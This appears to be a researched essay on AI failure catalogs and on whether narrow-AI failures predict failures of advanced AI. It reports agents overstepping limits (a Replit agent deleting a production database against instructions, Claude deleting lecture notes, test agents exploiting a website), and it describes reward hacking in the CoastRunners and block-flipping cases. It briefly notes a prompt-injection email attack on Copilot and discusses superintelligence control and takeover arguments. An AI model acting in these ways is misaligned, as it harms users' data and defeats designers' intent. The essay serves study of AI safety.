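# What catalogs of narrow AI failures can tell us about advanced AI

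## What are the catalogs of AI failures, and what do they record?

A catalog of AI failures collects cases in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it, or did something its designers did not want. Researchers, charities and governments have compiled such catalogs since 2016. The best known collect news stories about products in use, such as a driverless car that killed a pedestrian or a face recognition system that led to a wrongful arrest. Others record odd behavior seen in laboratories or reports from security researchers. The people who compile the catalogs mostly want to prevent the same failures from happening again, but many writers also cite them as evidence about far more capable AI systems. How well the catalogs support such claims depends first on what they record.

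### Terms

A narrow system, such as an image classifier, a Go program or a driverless car, does one task or works in one domain. A general agent uses tools to pursue goals over many steps and across many domains. For example, an assistant might search the web, write and run code, and rearrange a user's files for one job. Coding agents fall in between, but closer to general agents, because they act through tools and with a user's permissions.

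In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) borrow the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of failure as an event in which a system does not perform its expected function, over a specified time and under specified conditions. New Zealand's automated passport checker failed in this sense when it rejected an Asian applicant's photograph because the subject's eyes were supposedly closed. The definition depends heavily on what is expected of the system, and Scott and Yampolskiy do not apply it strictly. They count Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre as a failure because many Western observers would call the consequences harmful, though they grant that the software has exactly its intended effect.

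An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system was involved in harm or near harm. On 9 November 2026, an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and struck a stone wall. Nobody was injured, the city suspended the service, and the event became number 1825 in the AI Incident Database. Failures and incidents only partly overlap. Under the database's rulebook, *Editorial and Research Guide* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a deepfake scam is an incident even if the software that made the fake worked as designed. A chatbot's wrong answer is a failure, but the rulebook normally excludes it if nobody relied on it.

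A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Atherton and McGregor call it a near harm, and they require that something outside the system prevented the damage. It is a near miss if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. Fields differ in how they use the word "incident". Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use it for events that caused or could have caused harm. In aviation, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", and one that burns them is an "accident".

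A failure type is a class of failures that share a cause. Two cases of a car hitting a pedestrian belong to the same type only if the same thing went wrong in both.

### News-based incident databases

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, opened the AI Incident Database to the public in November 2020. The Partnership's *When AI Systems Fail* explains that the database was created because practitioners had no widely used central place to learn about past failures. It was modeled on aviation, where shared accident records had helped cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970. A separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database.

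Anyone may submit a report, and human editors decide what to do with it. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, they look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The system has a causal role if the harm probably would not have occurred in much the same way without it. By default, editors exclude forecasts, general criticism of a technology, routine downtime, and errors confined to testing. The database records public allegations without judging whether they are true, so its titles often include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

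*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that two years after the AI Incident Database launched, its review queue had filled up with "issues", risks of harm that did not qualify as incidents because they were not tied to a harmful event. It proposes a second tier for issues and a category of "variants" for repeats of a known incident with the same system and similar causes and harms.

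An entry in the main tier has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for the alleged developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the system. Editors attach the source documents. If a second newspaper article appears, or a lawsuit follows two years later, they add a report to the existing entry instead of creating a new incident. In mid-November 2026 the newest entry was number 1828, in which AI agents being tested by the firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The total number of incidents differs slightly from that number because editors retire duplicates. The catalog is growing quickly. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new incident numbers for May to July alone.

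AIAAIC is a year older and broader in scope. Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019, at first as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to Baselight's *Number Of AI Incidents And Controversies, 2012–2021*. The initials are spelled out in the title of a short notice from beSpacific, *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, which puts the spreadsheet at more than 1,000 entries. The notice mentions GPT-4, so the count dates from 2023 or later. Each row has a title, type, year, country, sector, operator and purpose, with a link to a longer description. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) notes that the project's curators choose entries by hand. Because the catalog includes controversies, a public dispute about an algorithm can qualify even if no system malfunctioned.

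The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses software to collect AI incidents and hazards from the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure, in use since November 2024. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. One language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger model then labels each remaining event an incident, meaning that AI led to actual harm, or a hazard, meaning that it plausibly could. The models next label the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the label that the majority of its articles received. Another model uses three articles to write the title and summary and fill in the fields for harm type, severity and affected groups. The OECD reports around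 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another.

By mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the number in the AI Incident Database. Much of the gap comes from different rules about what to include. One of the monitor's November entries reports that Anthropic's Claude deleted law professor William Baude's lecture notes during a routine editing task; he later recovered the files. That entry is relevant to the study of AI failures, but the same week's hazards also include Norwegian limits on new data centers and a German official's prediction that the country would lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Atherton and McGregor's editors at the AI Incident Database would by default reject the prediction because no event had taken place.

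### Researchers' lists of examples

A different sort of catalog comes from people who build AI systems and collect the strange things that happen in their experiments. The most cited is a list of specification gaming, the behavior in which a system satisfies the literal objective while defeating its purpose. (Researchers also call this reward hacking when the objective is a training reward or a score.)

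The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system toward whatever behavior earns more reward, and they used the game's score as the reward. CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

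Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, explain the result by the way the points work. The targets acted as a shaping reward, a payment along the way that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping is safe if it is "potential-based": roughly, each step pays only the change in some measure of progress. Write that measure as Φ, the position before a step as s and the position after it as s′, and the payment for the step is

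F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. With γ at 1, any loop that returns to its starting point adds up to zero, so circling earns nothing. The boat's targets paid out afresh on every lap, and under that rule circling was the best policy available. Krakovna and colleagues place the fault in the specification of the task and none of it in the learning algorithm, which did its job rather well.

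Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started the list in April 2018 with 30 examples, drawn largely from earlier collections by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others. Anyone can propose a case through a form. Krakovna then checks whether it is a real instance of gaming and clearly a hack, not just a surprising or second-rate solution. Each entry has a short summary in a common format and a reference to the original source. By April 2020 the list had about 60 examples and was still taking contributions. In one example, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead.

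Whether an example belongs on the list depends on a judgment about what the designers intended, and some cases are hard to judge. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which astonished Go experts and proved pivotal, was also an unforeseen way to meet a stated objective. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as the flipped block and concede that they have no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution. An example doesn't need to have caused harm to be listed, and most of those they describe happened in simulators or laboratories.

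### Taxonomies

Taxonomies sort cases that have already been gathered. Scott and Yampolskiy offered an early one in 2019, after Yampolskiy had compiled a timeline of several dozen failures. They code each failure on four dimensions. Consequences combine a scale (individual, corporation or community) with a kind of effect, such as physical, financial or cultural. Agency is the degree of human intention, from accidental through negligent and intentional to malicious. Preventability ranges from trivially preventable to unpreventable. The last is the stage of the product's life at which the failure originated, from concept to decommissioning. Scott and Yampolskiy admit that the codes for agency and preventability are partly subjective.

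The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, built its taxonomy around harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an AI harm requires an entity that experienced a harm event or harm issue, and a direct link between that harm and an AI system's behavior. Two annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues review the result. Annotators found differential treatment by race in 43 incidents, but only 37 of them met the definition of AI harm. The taxonomy also records the sector, the system's autonomy, and whether the event took place during a test.

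The MIT AI Incident Tracker extends CSET's categories and replaces the annotators with a language model. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described the first version, which rated ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy infringement and harm to democratic norms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now adds psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation, for a total of 13, and has five levels of severity for each, from Negligible to Catastrophic. Because the scale applies to single incidents, it misses harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. In Mylius's spot checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about a fifth of incidents. The MIT group has since reported that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree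 with each other. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and all of them come from the AI Incident Database, so it adds labels but no new cases.

One event shows how the schemes differ. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The AI Incident Database collects 25 reports on the crash under *Incident 4*. The codes and risk labels below are published, while the remarks on CSET's four elements and MIT's severity scale come from applying those schemes' rules to the facts.

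| Scheme | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Scott and Yampolskiy | Physical harm to an individual (CIP); negligent (AN); preventable with some difficulty (PS); introduced in testing (LT) | The technical fault; how severe the injury was |
| CSET | All four elements of AI harm are present: Herzberg, her death, the direct link, the driving system. No "special interest intangible harm", the field that covers matters such as bias | Negligence and preventability; the technical fault |
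| MIT tracker | Harm chiefly on the physical scale, with Negligible for types of harm that nobody reported. Risk labels: "lack of capability or robustness", AI as main cause, unintentional, post-deployment | Preventability; the safety driver's part; the particular fault |

Scott and Yampolskiy trace the failure to testing, but the MIT classifier labels it post-deployment, even though the car was a test car. The classifier also lists the AI as the main cause, though several of the attached reports concern the human safety driver, who, according to police, was streaming a television show until about the time of the crash.

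More troubling, an analyst could fill in nearly every cell of the table the same way under two different accounts of the fault. Scott and Yampolskiy say the software dismissed the pedestrian as a false alarm, after too many reactions to real false alarms had made the ride jerky. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, used documents from federal investigators to report that Uber had not programmed the car to recognize and react to jaywalkers at all. A badly set trade-off between comfort and caution calls for a different repair than a missing category does, and suggests different things about other cars.

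### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues at the software company Anaconda built the newest catalog, from September 2026, to record how AI agents come to fail. They observe that general databases do not consistently record which tools an agent used, how much autonomy it had, or what it was responding to. They searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, court records and academic demonstrations, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Every record needs a retrievable source and a verbatim quotation that establishes the event. Another 52 leads without such support are kept separately and excluded from all the statistics.

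The registry covers generative systems and physical autonomous machines. It leaves out deepfakes, audits of biased output and older classifiers that decide eligibility, so it lacks much of what the news-based databases contain. For each record, Kumar and colleagues note who acted (the agent itself, in 380 cases), what triggered the event, which capabilities the system had, what guardrails were in place, and how the event came to light. They mark a field as unknown when the source does not settle it.

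The catalogs also distinguish harm that happened from harm shown to be possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry codes the deletion as realized harm. It codes the email attack as a demonstration because no customer suffered a documented loss. Only 184 of the registry's 487 records involve realized harm, so the total is not a count of harms that occurred. Realized harm appears in 2 of the 199 records that became public through responsible disclosure, where a researcher or vendor reports a vulnerability, and in 87 of the 92 safety failures, in which no attacker supplied a trigger.

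Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the labels. One curator assigned or settled them, and the second reviewer could see them while checking, so there is no measure of how often two people working independently would agree.

### Sorting by harm and sorting by cause

The boat race also has an entry in a harm-based catalog, the AI Incident Database, where it fits poorly. *Incident 65* lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and the harmed party. The database's editors now presume against including errors that stay inside testing, so they might well reject it today. The automatic search for similar incidents, which compares the wording of entries, matches it with biased sentiment analysis, gender bias in Google Translate and an attack on Tesla's lane recognition, none of which involves a system that games its score. Krakovna's list groups the boat race with the flipped block, which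 does.

Harm depends as much on where people use a system as on how it works. A video game boat that circled for points instead of finishing did no harm, but the same behavior in a machine that ran something important could do a great deal. An industrial robot that crushes a worker and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can receive the same severity score even if their internal workings have nothing in common. The boat circled because its score rewarded hitting targets and not finishing, so anyone applying the example to another system has to show that it learns or works under a similar condition. A missing category for jaywalkers is a reason to check other driving software for the same omission, but hardly a reason to worry about a coding agent, however terrible the crash.

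Some harm-based catalogs do label causes. The first edition of CSET's taxonomy has a field for the nature of the problem, with three values: specification, robustness (the system could not cope with its inputs or surroundings) and assurance (nobody could adequately monitor or control it). Annotators marked the boat race "specification", in line with Krakovna and colleagues. The MIT classifier labeled it "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The two labels lead to different predictions. If the problem was a badly written reward, it should recur wherever designers reward the wrong thing, and better rewards should help. If the agent had goals of its own, a better reward might not be enough, but there is no evidence from the boat race that it did, apart from the label.

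Causes are also harder to learn than harms. Reporters knew within a day that the Uber car had killed someone. The explanation about jaywalkers came about twenty months later, in more than 400 pages of investigators' reports and supporting documents. The OECD's monitor gathers articles on an event for only four days, too short a time to capture an explanation like this one.

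## What did the first compilers conclude about advanced AI?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was one of the first people to collect AI failures and use them to draw conclusions about systems far more capable than any that existed. In June 2016, his article *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine* (Yampolskiy, 2016) cited market crashes caused by trading software, accidents with self-driving cars, and chatbots that turned racist. That October, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) gave a timeline of failures from 1959 to 2016 and extrapolated from them to future AI. (The co-author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, is evidently a joke.) *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018) presented a successor to the timeline, with several dozen entries,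 as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures.

The argument has four steps, all of which appear in the 2016 version. The 2018 abstract repeats, almost word for word, both the last step and the forecast of more frequent and more serious failures.

1. Recorded AI failures have risen exponentially.
2. The failures are instances of a general rule: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X."
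3. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a general agent that can switch to a new domain without a redesign, is a superset of all narrow systems. It will therefore have all their failures, along with combinations of those failures and entirely new ones.
4. A single failure of a superintelligent system, one well beyond human ability, may be a catastrophe from which nobody can recover.

### The exponential trend

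Three rules decide what goes on the 2016 timeline. An entry must be a failure of the intelligence that the designers meant the system to have, which is supposed to exclude ordinary software faults and industrial accidents. Only the first occurrence of a particular failure counts, even if the same problem came up again in later years. Hacking and other deliberate causes are out. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker observe that even so, the timeline "has an exponential trend". Sorted by year, it looks like this:

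| Year | Entries | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1 | The General Problem Solver could not solve real-world problems |
| 1960–1981 | 0 | |
| 1982 | 1 | Software for making discoveries discovered how to cheat |
| 1983 | 1 | An early warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack |
| 1984–2009 | 0 | |
| 2010 | 1 | Trading software caused a "flash crash" in the stock market |
| 2011 | 1 | An assistant told to "call me an ambulance" began calling the user Ambulance |
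| 2012 | 0 | |
| 2013 | 1 | Neural networks saw phantom objects in noise |
| 2014 | 0 | |
| 2015 | 4 | Inappropriate email replies; a factory robot killed a man; an image tagger labeled black people as gorillas; a filter let adult content through |
| 2016 | 6 | A racially biased predictor of reoffending; superweapons in a video game; a patrol robot hit a child; a Go program lost a game; a fatal self-driving car crash; an abusive Twitter chatbot |
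| Total | 16 | |

Ten of the sixteen entries come from the last two years, but the running total does not have the fixed doubling time of exponential growth. It took thirty years to go from three to six, between 1983 and 2013, and then passed twelve within another three. At the end of 2014, the list had six failures in 55 years and no particular trend. The total jumped after that, but sixteen data points are too few to say much about the shape of a curve.

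Memory could account for a good part of the jump. Yampolskiy thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples, and people who try to think of AI failures in 2016 will mostly think of recent ones. It takes very little to get an exponential curve this way. Suppose that the same number of failures, c, happens every year, and that the chance of anyone recalling a failure shrinks by a constant proportion with each year that passes. The list will then contain

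c · e^(−ka)

failures from a years ago, where k is the speed of forgetting. Plotted from past to present, that is an exponential rise, even though the number of failures never changed.

Other failures occurred during the long gap in the middle of the timeline. Just before the list, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mention an agent that rode a bicycle in circles around its target and another that kept touching a soccer ball to collect credit for possession. They cite papers from 1998 and 1999 for these cases but include neither in the timeline. Scott and Yampolskiy later described a 1997 student program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. It evolved to win by requesting moves so far away that its opponents' software crashed. All of these might count as repeats of the 1982 cheating, but so would OpenAI's circling boat, which Yampolskiy added to a later version of the list.

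News coverage skews the list in the same direction as memory. Nine of the ten entries for 2015 and 2016 cite news outlets, and the tenth cites Google's own Gmail blog. The paper opens with the remark that not a day goes by without an article about some AI breakthrough, and when AI gets that much attention, a malfunction involving it is newsworthy. Kotaku, a gaming site, mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, when it reported the video game superweapons. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes what seems to be the same event more soberly, as a game AI exploiting a bug. The label "AI" also falls out of use at times. As Scott and Yampolskiy point out, far fewer vendors use it during an "AI winter", a period when interest and funding fall sharply, so a compiler who looks for AI failures from those years will miss some that people recorded as software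 failures.

The first-occurrence rule excludes repeated failures, such as another misfiring spam filter, so the timeline tracks new kinds of product rather than simply how much people use AI. Automatic email replies and patrol robots each get an entry when they first go wrong, so a burst of new products produces a burst of "first" failures even if every product is quite reliable. The count also depends on how finely the compiler divides the categories, since the patrol robot is a first only if patrol robots are separate from other robots that bump into people. A compiler who has forgotten the original failure may also list a repeat as a first. Scott and Yampolskiy cite an industrial robot that killed its operator in 1984. The 2016 paper excludes such early deaths because the machine's intelligence was not to blame, but it doesn't explain why the factory robot of 2015 was different.

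Later lists offer a partial check. Nearly all of the examples in Scott and Yampolskiy date from 2016 to 2019, so the examples again cluster in the years just before the list was compiled. Forgetting older failures would produce this pattern, but so would real exponential growth, because most failures would always be recent. A version from July 2020, which Yampolskiy published on the website Mind Matters as *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*, is much harder to reconcile with growth. It has twenty entries, thirteen of them from 2015 and 2016, and none from the three and a half years after that. Yampolskiy still describes the trend as exponential, and suggests that the timeline also reflects the AI winter. Evidently the collecting had stopped at the end of 2016, since the timeline would otherwise mean that AI stopped failing in new ways then.

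The number of failures almost certainly did rise, since many more people used AI in 2016 than in 1996, but we can't work out how fast from the timeline. Greater use can raise the number without any system becoming less reliable.

The list is even weaker evidence that failures are becoming more severe, which Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also expect. Both deaths on the list are recent, but the entry that could have led to by far the worst outcome, a false report of a nuclear attack, dates from 1983.

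Some of the entries make it unclear what counts as a failure. One is the General Problem Solver, an early research program that was less general than its name implied. Another is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which lost one game of a Go match that it won. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker count the victory among the great advances in AI in their introduction and the lost game among the failures a few pages later. They acknowledge that the list could grow "almost infinitely" depending on what one includes, and that on the most extreme reading any program with an "if statement" is a narrow AI and all of its bugs are AI failures. If examples are practically unlimited, the number listed for any given year depends mainly on where the compiler stopped.

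### "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X"

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concede that this rule may seem trivial, but they call it a powerful tool for predicting the failures of narrow systems. They use it to make eight predictions, including that software that writes jokes will occasionally fail to be funny and that a robot explorer on Mars will misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater.

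These predictions have no dates, rates or levels of severity, and the rule could not have supplied any. Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

which approaches 1 as n grows, for any p above zero. If p is one in ten, a failure is more likely than not after seven uses. If p is one in a billion, it takes about 690 million uses. Both systems "eventually fail", and the rule treats them alike, although the first is useless for most purposes and the second might be safer than anything people have built.

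Even the claim that a system will eventually fail assumes that p, its chance of failure on each use, does not drop too quickly. If p starts at one in ten and engineers halve it after every use, the system has about an 81 percent chance of never failing.

The rule also seems hard to disprove. In the same paper, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker propose a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which holds that every security system eventually fails, and advise anyone whose system has not failed to "just wait longer". One could give that answer to any record of success, however long, so no such record could be a counterexample.

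Yampolskiy's own work seems to contain counterexamples, though. The 2016 introduction lists computers learning to play a perfect game of checkers as one of the advances. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) grants that one can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code and that such a program is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". (In a 2024 interview, however, he used a tic-tac-toe program as an example of an AI that will fail, by losing a game that it should draw.) The computer running the program will break down some day, but so will every machine, and the timeline was meant to leave out failures that have nothing to do with intelligence.

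The best of the eight predictions is that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients "in a way a real doctor would not". It still gives no error rate, but it gives some indication of the kind of error to expect, and a hospital could check for it. However, this prediction comes from the idea that machines do human tasks by different means, not from the rule about X, and that idea creates a problem for the next step.

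### General AI as a superset

The superset claim has an intuitive appeal. If a general agent can do everything that narrow systems do, it seems natural that it can also go wrong in every way that they do. Written out, the inference is:

- The tasks that a narrow system can do are a subset of the tasks that AGI can do.
- Therefore the failures of the narrow system are a subset of the failures of AGI.

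The second line does not follow, because failures depend on how a system does a task as well as on which task it is. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator can both multiply, but the child sometimes forgets to carry a digit. The calculator never does that, though it runs out of digits on a very large number.

People are a good test of the superset argument, because Yampolskiy and Spellchecker treat them as an example of general intelligence, since an average person can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter without a redesign. People can also recognize objects in pictures, so the argument implies that they should share the failures of image classifiers, including the phantom objects of 2013. But people don't see the objects that the networks reported in those noise patterns. Scott and Yampolskiy say that AI systems recognize images in ways unrelated to how humans do it, and that changes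 almost invisible to a person can fool the systems. They conclude that AI systems doing complex human tasks will fail in extremely unpredictable ways. If that's right, a list of how earlier systems failed at a task is a poor guide to how a system with a different design will fail at it.

The step nearly works if a general agent contains narrow systems, for instance if it sends photographs to an existing face recognition program. The agent would then inherit the program's errors, and errors from several components might combine, which is one possibility Yampolskiy and Spellchecker have in mind. Even then, the agent could catch some of the errors before acting on them, so it need not fail whenever a component does. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also expect AGI to fail in entirely new ways. It may well do so, but the list is no evidence for such failures, since by definition they are not on it.

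Not everyone who shares Yampolskiy's fears accepts the inheritance claim. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to become superintelligent and kill everyone would not make "clumsy mistakes", and that a visible disaster would almost have to come from a much dumber system. This disagreement is partly about what "failure" means. A superintelligent system might never misread a request for an ambulance yet still pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The superset argument does not distinguish misreading the request, which is a failure of competence, from pursuing the unintended goal, which need not involve any lack of competence.

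A better version of the argument would drop the claim about tasks and appeal to training. Systems trained in the same way may share faults even if they do quite different things. This argument could draw on the 2016 paper, which separates mistakes in the learning phase from mistakes in performance and describes how a system can learn "a different, but correlated function" from the one its designers wanted. The bicycle agent and OpenAI's boat both had incomplete rewards, and a general agent with an incomplete reward could go wrong for the same reason, even on a different task. Systems can also share faults because they learn from similar data. Scott and Yampolskiy cite a 2017 study in *Science* which found that AI systems absorbed racial and gender biases from the collections of text they learned from. A much more capable system that learns from similar text might well pick up similar biases.

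Under the superset argument, advanced AI will inherit the failures of narrow AI. The early papers support at most the weaker claim that it may, because later training could remove a fault or a better reward could prevent it. The weaker claim also covers fewer cases. Programmers wrote the General Problem Solver's search procedure by hand, so its shortcomings in 1959 have little bearing on a neural network that learns from text. The image tagger and the Twitter chatbot are more plausible candidates, since both learned from data that people had produced. Each failure would still need separate evidence that its cause is present in the newer system. Yampolskiy moved some way toward this view in 2020, when he wrote that some safety concerns will probably scale to more advanced systems and "others may not".

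### A single unrecoverable failure

Yampolskiy's conclusion depends mostly on its last step, which does not rely on the timeline. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker compare AI failures with computer security failures. When a security system fails, somebody loses money, privacy or occasionally a life, and the engineers get another chance. Narrow AI failures are about as serious. With a superintelligent system, they argue, a single failure could kill everyone, so "learning from failure is not an option" and no failure is acceptable.

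They give several reasons for thinking there would be no second try. Companies normally find faults by releasing unfinished software to test users, but a test release of a superintelligent system could itself be disastrous. Nobody knows what to look for after switching such a system on, or whether its effects would appear soon enough or close enough for anyone to notice. They also compare the problem to making a human being safe. People still lie and kill after thousands of years of law, religion, education and punishment. Yampolskiy later argued that AI safety should design for the worst case, as cryptographers do, and he takes the worst case to be a superintelligence that improves itself. He allows that there may be several attempts at easier versions of the problem, and that solving those could help build a set of tools.

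These considerations are serious, but they are about what a superintelligent system could do and how little anyone could do about it. They would be just as strong if the timeline listed far fewer failures or far more. The main question is whether control really is all or nothing. If a powerful system could fail in limited ways that people notice and correct, there would be many chances to learn, and its early failures would be useful evidence.

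There is also a gap where this step meets the rule about X. The rule promises only that some failure will occur, while the conclusion needs a catastrophic one. A superintelligent system that tells a bad joke has failed to do X, and everyone survives. If a share q of failures are catastrophic, then on the same simple model as before the chance of at least one catastrophe in n uses is

1 − (1 − pq)^n.

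Over a billion uses, the chance of at least one such failure is about 0.1 percent if pq is one in a trillion, and it is practically certain if pq is one in a million. The timeline contains no information about q for a superintelligent system. Yampolskiy would probably object that the model is wrong because it treats failures as bad luck. He regards AI safety as at least partly a contest with an intelligent opponent, who would look for the one weakness that the defenders missed. The objection is fair, but it also rests on a view of what such a system would be like, and the timeline provides no evidence for that view.

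Yampolskiy has since repeated the argument in much the same form. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2024 (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", by analogy with a perpetual motion machine. He said this would require writing the most complex software ever with no bugs on the first try, and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Fridman objected that there is a big leap from a system that does something unintended to one that kills billions of people. Yampolskiy agreed, but answered that today's systems do limited damage only because their capabilities are limited, and that the accidents in his collection were always proportionate to what the system could do.

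His own timeline doesn't support this very well. AlphaGo was among the most capable systems on it, and its failure resulted only in a lost game of Go. The early warning system of 1983 was primitive by comparison, but it informed decisions about nuclear war.

Fridman also argued that capabilities would grow gradually enough for people to see dangers coming and prepare. Yampolskiy replied that developers cannot predict a model's capabilities before training it, and that the model might already be dangerous by the time they test it.

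In the same Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he said he had stopped collecting accidents because there were too many. He had also come to doubt that they work as warnings. He compared them to vaccines, because people see an accident that kills twelve, notice that everyone else is still here, and carry on with less fear. His advice has hardened too. In 2016 he saw no conceivable way to enforce a ban on AGI, though he thought narrow systems could provide most of the benefits. By 2024 he was saying that the only way to win was not to play. The headline of a June 2026 VladTV interview, *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*, gives his current estimate.

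## Which failures get recorded, and which do not?

Yampolskiy's timeline depended on what one researcher and his online contacts could remember. Later databases have editors, submission forms and automated news searches, but they still contain only failures that people noticed and published. These failures probably differ from the unrecorded ones, and the resulting distortion, known as selection bias, is likely to be worst for the most advanced systems.

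### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six filters between a failure and a public database. A failure drops out at the first filter it does not pass. The paper's example of a failure with a poor chance of being recorded is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes residents of certain postcodes, whereas a fatal driverless-car crash has a good chance. The table illustrates how each might fare.

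| Filter | What has to happen | The credit-scoring model | The fatal crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody can observe the harm | Each applicant sees one refusal, and nobody compares postcodes | Witnesses see it at once |
| Attribution | Somebody recognizes an AI failure | Applicants blame the bank, or their own finances | The car had no driver |
| Recording | A record comes into being and survives | The lender replaces the model without studying its errors | Police reports and sensor logs exist |
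| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The lender has no reason to publish it | A regulator investigates, and reporters follow the case |
| Capture | A database picks up the report | No contributor reads the local newspaper | Many English-language articles appear |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Editors want a specific event and find only a pattern | A death is plainly an incident |

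Let p₁ be the chance that a failure passes the first filter, p₂ the chance that it passes the second if it has passed the first, and so on. Its chance of reaching the database is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

Mengesha and colleagues agree that the biases multiply, but they rate each kind of failure's chance of inclusion only as high, moderate or low. To see how strong the effect can be, suppose that failures like the crash have a 0.9 chance of passing each of the six filters, and failures like the credit model have a 0.5 chance. About 53 percent of the crashes get through, since 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, but only 1.6 percent of the credit failures do. If the two kinds of failure were equally common, the database would contain about 34 crashes for every credit failure, even though crashes are less than twice as likely to pass any one filter.

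A single reform would also have a limited effect because the probabilities are multiplied together. If a law made lenders disclose every credit failure they had on record, p₄ would rise from 0.5 to 1, but the share of failures that reached the database would rise to only 3.1 percent. The law would not reveal failures that nobody had detected or traced to the model.

### What the databases favor

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analyzed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. In 35 percent of them, one of 16 large technology companies had developed or deployed the system. At least 41 were Tesla crashes. The articles behind the entries were almost all in English.

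A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), merged the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and found 9,001 separate incidents between 2016 and September 2026. It could match 1,901 of these to reports that companies filed before and after the incident with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of shares. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76 percent of the matched incidents. That figure overstates how concentrated the databases are, because most of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the Commission. OpenAI, which the matching left out, had more incidents than any matched company except Alphabet. Because large companies have more users, they have more chances to fail, and some concentration would remain even if every failure were recorded.

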